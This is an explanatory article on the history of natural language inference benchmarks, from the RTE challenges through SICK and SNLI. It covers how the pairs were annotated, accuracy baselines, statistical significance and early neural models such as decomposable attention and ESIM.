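# Natural language inference benchmarks from RTE to Adversarial NLI, and how they saturated

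## What natural language inference is and how a benchmark scores it

Natural language inference (NLI), or textual entailment, is the task of judging whether a given text (the premise) supports, rules out or leaves open a statement (the hypothesis). Since 2005 researchers have used the task to measure how well machines understand language. They do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of examples with agreed answers, on which anyone can run a system and compare its score with others. The best known are the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) datasets of 2005 to 2011, the Stanford corpus SNLI (2015), MultiNLI (2018) and Adversarial NLI (2020). Scores repeatedly rose until researchers could learn little more from a dataset and built a harder one.

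### One premise, three hypotheses

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced SNLI, includes the instructions given to the people who wrote the dataset's examples. In those instructions, the premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment because it follows from the caption, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because it cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true, as the caption gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running.

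Entailment is directional. If two dogs are in a field, then animals are outdoors, but animals outdoors could be cows. Swapping the premise and hypothesis therefore changes this pair's label from entailment to neutral.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both refer to the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues point out that if annotators always assume a single event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about somebody eating a sandwich for lunch. If annotators never assume it, almost the only contradictions left involve sweeping universal claims. Dataset builders therefore have to choose a convention and get annotators to follow it.

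Neutral is the loosest label. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes it as a mixture of logically distinct cases: pairs on unrelated subjects, pairs whose hypothesis is more specific than the premise (the puppies and their stick), and pairs where how people use language, rather than what the words mean, blocks the inference. SNLI's annotators agreed least on neutral, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

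Some datasets, including those of the first RTE challenges, merge neutral and contradiction into one label, "no entailment", which makes the task two-way. In *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues (2008) made the three-way version the main task and called the neutral label "unknown".

### A standard looser than logic

Under the usual definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if an ordinary reader of the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The reader may draw on common background knowledge. The quoted wording is from *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines that NIST, the US standards institute, issued for a later RTE round.

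Logicians use a stricter standard than this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes several degrees of strictness. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", and the entailment would hold with any other adjectives in place of "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean, but given those meanings, the first cannot be true while the second is false. Everyday inference also accepts conclusions that could be false even when the premise is true. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some failed, and an NLI annotator might well label that as entailment, although the sentence would still be true if everybody had passed.

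The first RTE dataset, from a challenge backed by the European research network PASCAL, includes a premise that mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, concede in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. They marked the pair as true anyway, because they accepted very probable inferences. They told annotators to avoid pairs where the probability was positive but not clearly very high.

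Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this approach "entailment by democracy" and see a drawback in it. People make systematic reasoning errors, so a model could score well by reproducing them. This matters a good deal when testing whether a model reasons validly, though it hardly matters when studying how people read. The definition drew objections early on.

### Why researchers took it as a general test

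Dagan, Glickman and Magnini had a practical reason to stay close to ordinary reading. In 2005, researchers in question answering, summarisation and information extraction each tested their methods within their own application. Methods were hard to compare across applications, and researchers in one area might not know what those in another had tried. The organisers argued that all of these applications involve the same problem.

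To answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?" from the sentence "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory", a question-answering system has to establish that the sentence entails "Peugeot manufactures cars". Information extraction turns running text into database entries, and a program that records killings of civilians needs to recognise that "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian". A summariser can drop any sentence that the rest of the summary already entails. In translation, a correct translation and a reference translation should entail each other.

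Ten years later Bowman and colleagues gave a more theoretical reason. Entailment and contradiction are central to meaning at every level, from single words to whole texts, so a system that represents meaning well ought to get them right. But a system might also get the labels right without representing meaning well, and much of the later research on these benchmarks is about that possibility. The organisers of the first challenge wrote in the PASCAL volume that results on their dataset did not directly predict performance in any particular application, because annotators had picked the pairs by hand and kept the numbers of true and false cases equal.

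### Data splits, accuracy and baselines

Benchmark builders normally divide their examples into three parts. A system learns from the training set. Its developers use the development set to choose between versions and settings, and keep the test set for the final score. The separation matters because a system can memorise examples, and developers who try fifty versions on the test set will end up with one that happens to suit those items. SNLI has 550,152 pairs in its training set and 10,000 each in its development and test sets, and no caption occurs in more than one set.

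Every test item has a gold label, the answer the dataset counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's label matches the gold label. In SNLI, the gold label is the one that at least three of five people chose. About 2% of the pairs checked this way had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

An accuracy score means little unless it is compared with what a system could score without reading the text. Random guessing is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Always giving the most common label yields a score called the majority-class baseline, which equals random guessing when the labels are balanced but can be much higher when they aren't. In the 2008 RTE test set, 50% of the pairs were entailment, 35% unknown and 15% contradiction, so a program that always answered "entailment" would have scored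 50% on a three-way task. SNLI's three labels are almost evenly distributed, but if neutral and contradiction are merged into "no entailment", a program that always gives that answer scores 66%.

Two-way and three-way scores are not directly comparable. The best three-way run of 2008 had an accuracy of 68.5%, but the same answers scored 72.0% when Giampiccolo and colleagues rescored them with two labels.

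At the upper end, researchers usually report a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test under stated conditions. The score depends on those conditions. Teams who relabelled parts of the first RTE data matched the gold labels on 91% to 96% of pairs, but the organisers had already discarded about a third of the original pairs, mostly because two annotators had disagreed. Individual SNLI annotators matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, which slightly overstates their agreement because each annotator's own vote helped decide that label. Neither figure is an upper limit for a careful reader with plenty of time.

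Most of the strong systems since 2018 have been trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text. Researchers pre-trained BERT with masked language modelling, in which they hid a word in a passage and trained the model to guess it from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In fine-tuning, developers train the same model further on the labelled pairs of an NLI dataset, until it outputs a label for each new pair. Such a model, called a fine-tuned encoder, has been trained on examples from the same source as the test. Large language models, which learn in pre-training to predict the next word, can instead work from a written instruction and a few examples or none, so a score of 90% from one kind of model is not quite comparable to the same score from the other.

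### How large a gap has to be

A test set is only a sample of the items its makers could have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic. For a system with accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

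The standard error of the difference between two such systems is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. That gives 1.34 points, and 1.96 times that is 2.6. If we have only the two published scores, a gap on 1,000 items needs to be about 2.6 points before we can distinguish it from sampling error, so a system at 92% has not clearly beaten one at 90%.

A comparison can detect smaller differences in accuracy when both systems have answered the same items, because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The standard method is McNemar's test, which counts only the items that exactly one system got right. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) used the predictions of ten strong models to fit a formula for how often two models are both right or both wrong on an item. For two systems with accuracy near 90%, the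 formula gives about 93% of items, which leaves about 70 in 1,000 that exactly one system gets right. Two equally good systems would split these about evenly. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the split has to reach 44 to 26, a gap of 18 items or 1.8 percentage points.

This is the smallest observed gap that passes the test, but the true difference would have to be nearer 2.4 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. Card and colleagues work through a harsher case, with 500 items, a true difference of 2 points and models that agree on 90% of items. An experiment of that size gives a significant result only about one time in four, and the significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the chance of a significant result rises to nearly 80%.

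The same paper estimates that the smallest improvement over the best system of May 2020 that researchers could reliably detect was 0.67 points on one MultiNLI test set, which has 9,796 items, and 5.26 points on WNLI, an NLI test with 147 items. Papers had been reporting improvements on WNLI that averaged 1.72 points.

SNLI's writers produced three hypotheses for each caption, and items that share a premise are not fully independent, so the simple formula probably understates the standard error. Miller found that allowing for grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, but with groups of three it can grow by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. Language models also often give different answers to the same question on different runs, and averaging over runs removes that part of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the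 noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of an item-by-item comparison at about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

Improvements are harder to measure near the top of the scale. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) compares a gain from 98% to 98.1% with one from 80% to 81%. Both remove 5% of a system's errors, but on a test of 1,000 pairs, the first gain amounts to only one more correct answer.

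### Two meanings of saturation

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores have risen so far that it is no longer useful. They may mean that scores have reached the human baseline, or that nobody can tell the best systems apart by their scores any more. The first can happen without the second. Suppose people score 89% on a test of 10,000 items and five systems score 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%. Every system has passed the human baseline, but the gaps between them are too large to be due to chance, so the test still shows which systems are better at it.

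Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the second sense but also require scores to be close to the highest level that looks attainable on the benchmark. If the best systems have similar scores well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. The definition excludes human baselines because they are often missing or inconsistently measured, and the paper turns it into a numerical index.

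Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish tests on which the top two or three models score around 95% from tests on which most models score above 90%. They argue that only the second kind is obsolete, because a test that only a few models ace can still rank the rest. Such a test is useful for choosing among middling models, but it is little help in deciding which of the two best is better.

Neither kind of saturation shows by itself that the task is solved. A system with 90% on SNLI would outscore the average annotator and still miss the gold label on one pair in ten. A tie at the top may only mean that the test set is small. Most pairs of good systems will tie on WNLI, for example, because it has only 147 items. A model can also score high through shortcuts, by exploiting some regularity in how people wrote the examples without making the intended inference. Akhtar and colleagues allow that saturation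 can mean a solved task, provided the benchmark was a valid measure of that task. Running more systems on the same test set cannot establish that the benchmark was valid.

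## 2005 to 2011: the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges

### FraCaS and a task beneath many applications

In FraCaS, a European project that was a forerunner of the RTE challenges, semanticists (linguists who study meaning) wrote about 350 inference problems by hand between December 1993 and January 1996. Each problem has one or more premises and, in most cases, a question whose answer is yes, no or don't know. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) lists nine groups of problems, including quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis, comparatives and temporal reference. Bill MacCartney later rewrote the questions as statements, which gave the problems the form of ordinary NLI pairs.

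In one problem, the premise is "At most ten commissioners spend time at home" and the hypothesis is "At most ten commissioners spend a lot of time at home". The hypothesis follows, but it would not if both sentences began with "at least ten". The answer depends on the quantifier, not on facts about commissioners. The semanticists chose each problem to isolate one such phenomenon, so a wrong answer points to a specific gap in a system's abilities. They did not try to match how often these phenomena occur in ordinary text.

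Ido Dagan and Oren Glickman approached inference through its applications. They first proposed textual entailment as a shared task at a workshop in Grenoble in January 2004. They were interested in the many ways people can express one meaning. The organisers of the first challenge, including Dagan and Glickman, wrote in the PASCAL volume that most of the effort went into variation in words and syntax rather than "relatively delicate logical issues". Few RTE pairs therefore look like FraCaS problems.

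### The first round

For RTE-1, annotators gathered pairs in seven settings, each modelled on an application. In the question-answering setting, they took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?", found a passage that a working system had returned, and turned the question into a statement containing the proposed answer. In the translation setting, they compared a machine's output with a human translation of the same text. For the paraphrase setting, they replaced phrases in a news sentence with ones that a program had identified as equivalent. Two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.6. After the organisers discarded the disputed pairs, 567 remained for development and 800 for testing, half of them true.

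Sixteen groups entered systems, and most scored between 50% and 60%. With 800 balanced pairs, a run needed 53.5% accuracy to beat chance at the 5% significance level, and many runs fell short. The best runs that answered every pair, one from the MITRE Corporation and one from Bar-Ilan University, reached 58.6%. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, the overview of the 2009 round by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, gives 70% as the best RTE-1 result. That run, from Madrid, answered only 19% of the pairs, because the first round allowed systems to abstain.

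Much of the success came from pairs taken from "comparable documents", meaning news stories about the same event. Accuracy on these pairs reached 87%, probably because two similar sentences about one event usually do mean the same thing. Some systems beat chance only because of these pairs. Valentin Jijkoun and Maarten de Rijke reported in *Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2006) that the word-similarity system they entered scored 57.3%, which was better than guessing only because of a subset of the data.

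The organisers also noticed what would later be called an annotation artefact. They had told annotators to avoid a strong correlation between entailment and shared words, but the annotators overcorrected, so when the premise and hypothesis shared nearly all their words, more pairs were false than true. Three teams noticed this, and it affected the design or scores of their systems. So from the first NLI competition onwards, a system could benefit from how people had selected the examples.

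### More realistic pairs, longer premises and a third label

For the second round, the organisers wanted pairs closer to what an application would meet. In the call for participation, *The Second PASCAL RTE Challenge*, Bar-Haim (2005) promised examples based mostly on the outputs of actual systems in four settings: question answering, information retrieval, information extraction and summarisation. Wrong outputs were also useful because they supplied false pairs that a real system had treated as true. One RTE-2 premise quotes a health official who stresses that "this is not a confirmed case of rabies", and the hypothesis is "A case of rabies was confirmed."

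*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes the procedure in more detail. For information extraction, annotators ran extraction programs on news articles and turned correctly extracted relations into true pairs and mistaken ones into false pairs. For summarisation, they picked two sentences with many words in common from stories about the same event and cut pieces from the hypothesis until the premise fully entailed it. Three annotators judged every pair. Agreement between two annotators averaged 87.8%, with a kappa of 0.75, and the organisers removed the 19.2% of pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Annotators usually disagreed because the hypothesis was slightly more specific than its premise or stated as fact what the premise gave as somebody's opinion.

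RTE-3 also introduced longer premises, up to a paragraph, for about 17% of the test pairs. Systems averaged 58.7% on these and 61.9% on the short ones. By RTE-5 the average premise had grown to about 100 words, from around 25 in RTE-1, while hypotheses stayed at about eight words. In the longer passages, systems had to work out what pronouns and descriptions such as "the company" referred to. By then the organisers also no longer edited the source text, so typing errors and ungrammatical sentences stayed in.

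NIST piloted the three-way task alongside RTE-3, a year before the task joined the main competition. NIST also asked for a justification of each answer, because users were unlikely to trust a program that gave none. In 2009 the teams' best three-way runs averaged 56.1%, only six points above the majority-class baseline.

### Searching whole document collections

In all of these rounds, people picked each pair by hand, so the proportion of true pairs was arbitrary. For a pilot task in RTE-5, the organisers gave systems a hypothesis and ten news articles on a topic, and asked for every sentence that entailed the hypothesis. One hypothesis was "Seven submariners were onboard the AS-28". One sentence that entails this hypothesis says that "it" was carrying six sailors and a representative of the manufacturer. A system has to identify "it" as the submarine from elsewhere in the article, count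 the representative as part of the crew, and add six and one.

Entailing sentences are rare in real documents. Of 17,280 judgements in the pilot's test set, 800 were positive, so a program that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of 95%. The organisers therefore scored systems on precision P, the share of returned sentences that really entail the hypothesis, and recall R, the share of entailing sentences that the system returned. They combined the two in the F-measure,

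F = 2PR/(P + R).

The best of eight teams reached an F-measure of 45.6. Bentivogli and colleagues then scored higher, at 47.2, by using each hypothesis as a query for Lucene, an ordinary text search engine, and counting the ten top-ranked sentences as entailing it.

This kind of search became the main task in RTE-6 (2010) and RTE-7 (2011). To keep the labelling manageable, the organisers used Lucene to preselect up to 100 candidate sentences for each hypothesis, which left out about a fifth of the entailing sentences. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues report in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that the best RTE-7 system scored 48.0, compared with 37.4 for taking Lucene's top five sentences. The typical system improved between the two years, but the best score barely changed.

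The table covers the main task of every round except RTE-6. The median is over each team's best run. The last column gives the score of a program that only counts shared words for RTE-1 to RTE-5, and the score of the search engine for RTE-7.

| Round | Development + test items | Annotator agreement | Teams | Best | Median | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 (2005) | 567 + 800 | about 80% (kappa 0.60) | 16 | 58.6% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
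| RTE-2 (2006) | 800 + 800 | – | 23 | 75.4% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| RTE-3 (2007) | 800 + 800 | 87.8% (kappa 0.75) | 26 | 80.0% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| RTE-4 (2008) | 0 + 1,000 | – | 26 | 74.6% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| RTE-5 (2009) | 600 + 600 | about 75% (all three annotators) | 20 | 73.5% | 61.5% | 57.5% |
| RTE-7 (2011) | 21,420 + 22,426 sentence judgements | kappa 0.985, after correction of slips | 13 | F 48.0 | F 41.9 | F 37.4 |

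### What the systems did

The simplest systems treated a sentence as a bag of words and ignored their order. Bar-Ilan's RTE-1 entry, one of the two best, was a probabilistic version of this. For each word in the hypothesis, it looked for the premise word that best supported it, and it estimated the strength of that support from how often the two words occurred together on the web. It then multiplied the results:

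P(h | p) = ∏ⱼ maxᵢ P(hⱼ | pᵢ),

where hⱼ is the j-th word of the hypothesis h and pᵢ the i-th word of the premise p. A single unsupported word brings the whole product down. The Madrid team used BLEU, a measure that scores machine translations by counting the word sequences they share with a human translation. They labelled a pair as true if BLEU exceeded 0.157, the threshold that worked best on the development set.

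Such methods cannot tell "France beat Italy" from "Italy beat France", and they fail on the rabies pair, in which every content word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Many teams therefore parsed both sentences and compared their parse trees, for example by adding up weights for the edits that turn one tree into the other. In *Definition and Analysis of Intermediate Entailment Levels*, Bar-Haim, Szpektor and Glickman (2005) analysed a sample of RTE pairs by hand to see what such methods could achieve in principle. Matching on words and syntax together came closer to real entailment than matching on words alone.

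Lucy Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft examined the whole RTE-1 test set and judged that a perfect program could settle 37% of the pairs using syntax alone, and 49% using syntax and a thesaurus. If the program with the thesaurus guessed at random on the remaining 51%, it would score about 74%. The best real system scored about 16 points lower, so there was a lot to gain from better parsing and matching, even without deeper reasoning.

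Five RTE-1 systems instead translated both sentences into formal logic and used a theorem prover to look for a proof. Johan Bos and Katja Markert found proofs for fewer than 4% of the test pairs, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. Their run with logical inference scored 56.3%, compared with 55.5% for their run with word overlap alone, a difference of about six pairs. A proof needs every step spelled out, including facts too obvious for anyone to write down, and it fails if any part of the translation into logic is wrong. Some later teams did better. Marta Tatu and Dan Moldovan came second in RTE-3 with 72%, combining logical inference with a large knowledge base derived from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings and their relations.

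Nearly every team used WordNet or similar resources, but it was hard to say how much they helped. In RTE-5 the organisers required teams to rerun their systems with one resource removed at a time. In the 19 tests that removed WordNet, accuracy fell in nine, stayed the same in three and rose in seven. The largest drop was four points, or 24 of the 600 test pairs, and the largest rise was two points, or 12 pairs, so some of these effects may be noise. The effects also depended on how each system used the resource, and Bentivogli and colleagues warn that the results are not really comparable.

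### How far ahead of word counting?

The best score rose from 58.6% to 75.4% to 80.0% over the first three rounds, partly because the later datasets were easier. According to Poliak, MacCartney ran the same bag-of-words model on all three sets and found that RTE-2 was roughly 4% easier than RTE-1 and RTE-3 roughly 9% easier.

The word counts fit this. In the RTE-1 test set, the premise contained 69% of the hypothesis's words on average when the pair was true and 64% when it was false. In RTE-3 the averages were 71% and 54%, so word overlap was a much better guide to the answer. The counting baseline in the table scored 62.4% on RTE-3, above the median team. The median team beat the baseline by less than one point in RTE-1, less than two in RTE-4, and at least four in RTE-2 and RTE-5.

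The third label made counting shared words less useful, because contradictions tend to repeat the premise's words and change one detail. In one RTE-5 pair, Volvo is a Swedish car manufacturer in the premise and a Finnish one in the hypothesis. Word overlap in the RTE-5 test set was 79% for contradictions, 77% for entailments and 62% for unknowns. But contradictions made up only 15% of the pairs, and a program that counted shared words could still get most of the unknowns right.

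The RTE-3 winner showed clearer progress. Andrew Hickl and Jeremy Bensley's system scored 80%, about eight points ahead of Tatu and Moldovan's, but sampling error on 800 pairs could explain a gap of only about four points. The winning system used a large corpus of additional entailment examples, and Giampiccolo and colleagues cite the system as evidence that large resources were crucial to performance.

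Scores also varied a lot by setting. RTE-3 systems averaged 71% on question-answering pairs but only 52% on information-extraction pairs, barely better than chance. The organisers did not determine why. One likely cause is that the false extraction pairs came from programs' mistakes, and such mistakes often reuse the premise's words. In one pair, the premise is that a digital rights group has asked Italy's government to investigate Sony, and the hypothesis is that the government investigates Sony.

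### Linguistic inference or human judgement

The challenge defined entailment as what an ordinary reader would conclude. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to this definition within months, arguing in 2005 that the RTE pairs mixed several kinds of inference. Some were entailments proper, and some were conventional implicatures, which come with particular words. For example, "Even Kim passed" conveys that Kim was an unlikely case. Others were conversational implicatures, which a listener draws because speakers are normally cooperative, and others depended on facts about the world. The three wanted linguistic inferences kept separate from world knowledge. In a passage that Poliak quotes, they wrote that language systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world", although a system that could not handle textual inference had no claim to understand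 language.

A system that gets a pair wrong may have misread the sentence, or it may have read it correctly but lacked a fact, and an accuracy score does not distinguish the two. The guidelines were vague about which facts a system should have. The RTE-3 guidelines mention that a country's capital lies in that country and that a prime minister is a citizen of the state, "and so on".

Christopher Manning took the other side in *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a Stanford talk, which described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. He too disliked the word "entailment", which he thought was being used too far from its technical meaning, but he disagreed about what to do with the task. His argument was based on applications. For example, a program that fills a database of company officers might read that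 Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and took the helm in 1992. It should record that he has been chief executive, and its users will not care whether it inferred this from the meaning of "helm" or from knowledge of how companies work.

It is also hard to separate knowledge of what words mean from knowledge of the world. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018) lists the knowledge required by individual RTE-5 pairs. In one pair, a system must infer from "a river floods" that the river overflows its banks. That could be part of the meaning of "flood" or a fact about rivers, and the paper draws on WordNet's definitions for both kinds of knowledge.

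In practice the organisers kept to human judgement but came to limit the role of background knowledge. By RTE-7 the guidelines allowed a premise and background knowledge together to entail a hypothesis, but not background knowledge alone. An RTE-5 pair shows what such a rule excludes. The premise reports children's deaths from an infection in the Chinese provinces of Henan and Shandong, and the hypothesis is that Shandong is not far from Henan. The provinces share a border, so the hypothesis is true, but the gold label is "unknown" because nothing in the premise supports it.

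This seems a sensible compromise for a test of reading, but it did not address the diagnostic complaint, since the main score still combined all kinds of inference. Annotators can supply human judgements without knowing any semantics, a practical advantage that mattered later.

### Too few pairs to train a neural network

RTE-1 to RTE-5 contain 6,767 pairs, including the test sets, and no round had more than 800 for development. That was enough for the methods of the time, because they had few parameters to fit. The Madrid team used the development set to choose one number, the BLEU threshold. Others used it to weight a modest set of features, and took their knowledge of words from WordNet or the web.

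A neural network that starts from random weights has no such knowledge. It would have to learn from the labelled pairs that flooding involves overflowing and that a peasant is a civilian, and most such facts appear in one pair or none. A balanced yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so a network can learn very little about a vocabulary of thousands of words from 800 labels. With many thousands of adjustable weights, it can memorise all 800 answers and still do no better than chance on new pairs. Poliak likewise notes that FraCaS, with only a few hundred problems, is too small to train deep learning models.

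The search tasks had more labels but not much more variety. RTE-7's development set has 21,420 judgements, of which 1,136 are positive, but they concern only 284 hypotheses. The RTE pairs became useful for neural networks only after researchers began pre-training the networks on ordinary text. GLUE and SuperGLUE reused some of the old data at that point, and Adversarial NLI later drew some of its source texts from RTE-5.

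Producing more pairs in the same way was impractical. In RTE-5 an expert annotator created about six pairs an hour, and the organisers discarded around 45% of them, so the 1,200 pairs they kept took about 360 hours to produce, not counting the time other annotators spent judging them. At that rate, one person working full time would need about 83 years to produce a training set the size of SNLI's.

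## 2014 to 2018: large crowdsourced datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI

### SICK: captions edited by rule

One way to produce more pairs was to derive new sentences from existing ones by applying fixed rules. In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) used this method to make about 10,000 pairs, which they called SICK, for Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge. They simplified captions of photos and short videos, for example by putting verbs in the present tense, then applied the rules to each sentence to produce one with a similar meaning, one that contradicted it and one that used its words to say something else. "The turtle is following the fish" gave "The turtle is following the red fish", "The turtle isn't following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle", respectively. Crowdworkers, people paid through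 an online platform, labelled the resulting pairs.

According to *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016), contradictions that the rules made by adding a negation to the premise were fairly common in SICK and "extremely easy to detect". SICK was also still too small for neural networks, with 4,500 training pairs. A network that Bowman and colleagues trained on SICK alone got every training pair right but only 71.3% of the test pairs, while the best hand-engineered system scored 84.6%.

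### SNLI: three sentences for every caption

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues had people write new sentences instead of editing existing ones. They took the premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that other crowdworkers had written for about 30,000 photos in an earlier project. These captions describe what is visible, as in "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", whereas a photographer might have written "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula".

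The writers worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one caption, without the photo, and wrote three more: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. Nobody consulted the photos, because a system would have to find the label from the text alone.

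Each finished task added one pair for every label, so the labels were balanced. SNLI workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis, whereas annotators in the RTE challenges judged pairs that they or others had already assembled. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, an average of 228 pairs, or 76 captions, per person.

Bowman and colleagues then had about a tenth of the pairs relabelled, including the whole development and test sets. Four more people labelled each pair, which gave five votes with the writer's own. The team found that some early relabellers were guessing at random, so it deleted their work and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the relabelled pairs, and 2.0% had no gold label. The test set has 9,824 pairs after those without a gold label are removed.

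The majority matched the writer's intention on 91.2% of the relabelled pairs and differed from it on 6.8%. For the umbrella caption, one writer offered "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" as neutral. Two of the four relabellers agreed, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Most training pairs were not relabelled, so their labels reflect only the writer's intention. If the checked pairs are typical, a majority of five labels would fail to confirm about 9% of the training labels. Five is still a small sample, and researchers later had 100 people relabel some of the pairs.

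### Both sentences describe one photo

The caption task also gave SNLI a way to handle the problem of the two sinking boats, which is deciding when two sentences describe the same event. People without training in semantics are unlikely to apply a rule for this consistently. The same problem affects objects and places. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

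SNLI's crowd workers hardly had to think about whether two sentences referred to the same thing, because both had to describe one photo. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could assume that the dog was the most prominent thing in the picture, and probably the only dog, and write a false caption about it. Bowman and colleagues say that this greatly reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it.

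The solution made contradiction much broader than it is in ordinary speech. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". Both could be true on the same afternoon in different places, but all five people chose contradiction because one photo could not show both. Changing the subject is therefore often enough to produce a contradiction. In *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, Wang and Jiang (2015) discuss a premise about a dog jumping for a Frisbee and a hypothesis about a cat washing its face. They point out that once a system has seen that the cat does not match the dog, it can already be fairly confident of a contradiction.

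A system trained on this convention can make mistakes on other datasets. When Bowman and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained network on SICK, it scored only 46.7%. It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, possibly because the two projects had presented the labelling task differently.

### From 78% to 93%

SNLI was large enough to train neural networks. These networks represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that developers usually compute beforehand from a large amount of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Bowman and colleagues used a type of recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a summary of the sentence after each word. Their system summarized the premise and the hypothesis separately, as 100 numbers each, and a second network used both summaries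 to choose a label. The system's accuracy was 77.6%.

A much simpler classifier scored 78.2%. It used the word overlap and length difference between the sentences, the words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis, and combinations of premise and hypothesis words. Without features for particular words, it scored only 50.4%. These features helped with as few as 100 training examples. By then, the classifier had already learned to associate "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, because most of the photographed scenes are outdoors.

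The next gains came from networks that compared the two sentences before compressing each into a single summary. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) first had the network process the hypothesis with the premise's summary already in memory, which gave 80.9%. They then added attention, which lets the network draw on individual premise words for each word of the hypothesis, and reached 83.5%. Wang and Jiang used another LSTM to accumulate the results of these word-by-word comparisons. Their system tended to retain mismatches and discard matches, and it scored 86.1%.

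Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, removed the recurrent network altogether. Let aᵢ be the embedding of the i-th word of one sentence and bⱼ that of the j-th word of the other. A small network F transforms both, and their product gives a score for how relevant the words are to each other:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ).

The model turns the scores for word i into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the words of the other sentence:

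βᵢ = Σⱼ [exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)] bⱼ.

A second network compares aᵢ with βᵢ, its soft match in the other sentence. The model does the same in the opposite direction, adds up the comparisons for each sentence and classifies the result. Suppose the premise is that thunder and lightning are keeping Bob awake in his room. Matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" is enough to show that this contradicts "It is sunny outside". The calculation ignores word order, yet the model scored 86.3%, the same as the best earlier system, with about a ninth as many parameters. Adding a little information about word order raised the score to 86.8%.

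*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) brought back recurrent networks, using them both before and after the attention step. Its model, ESIM, scored 88.0%, or 88.6% when combined with a version that used parse trees.

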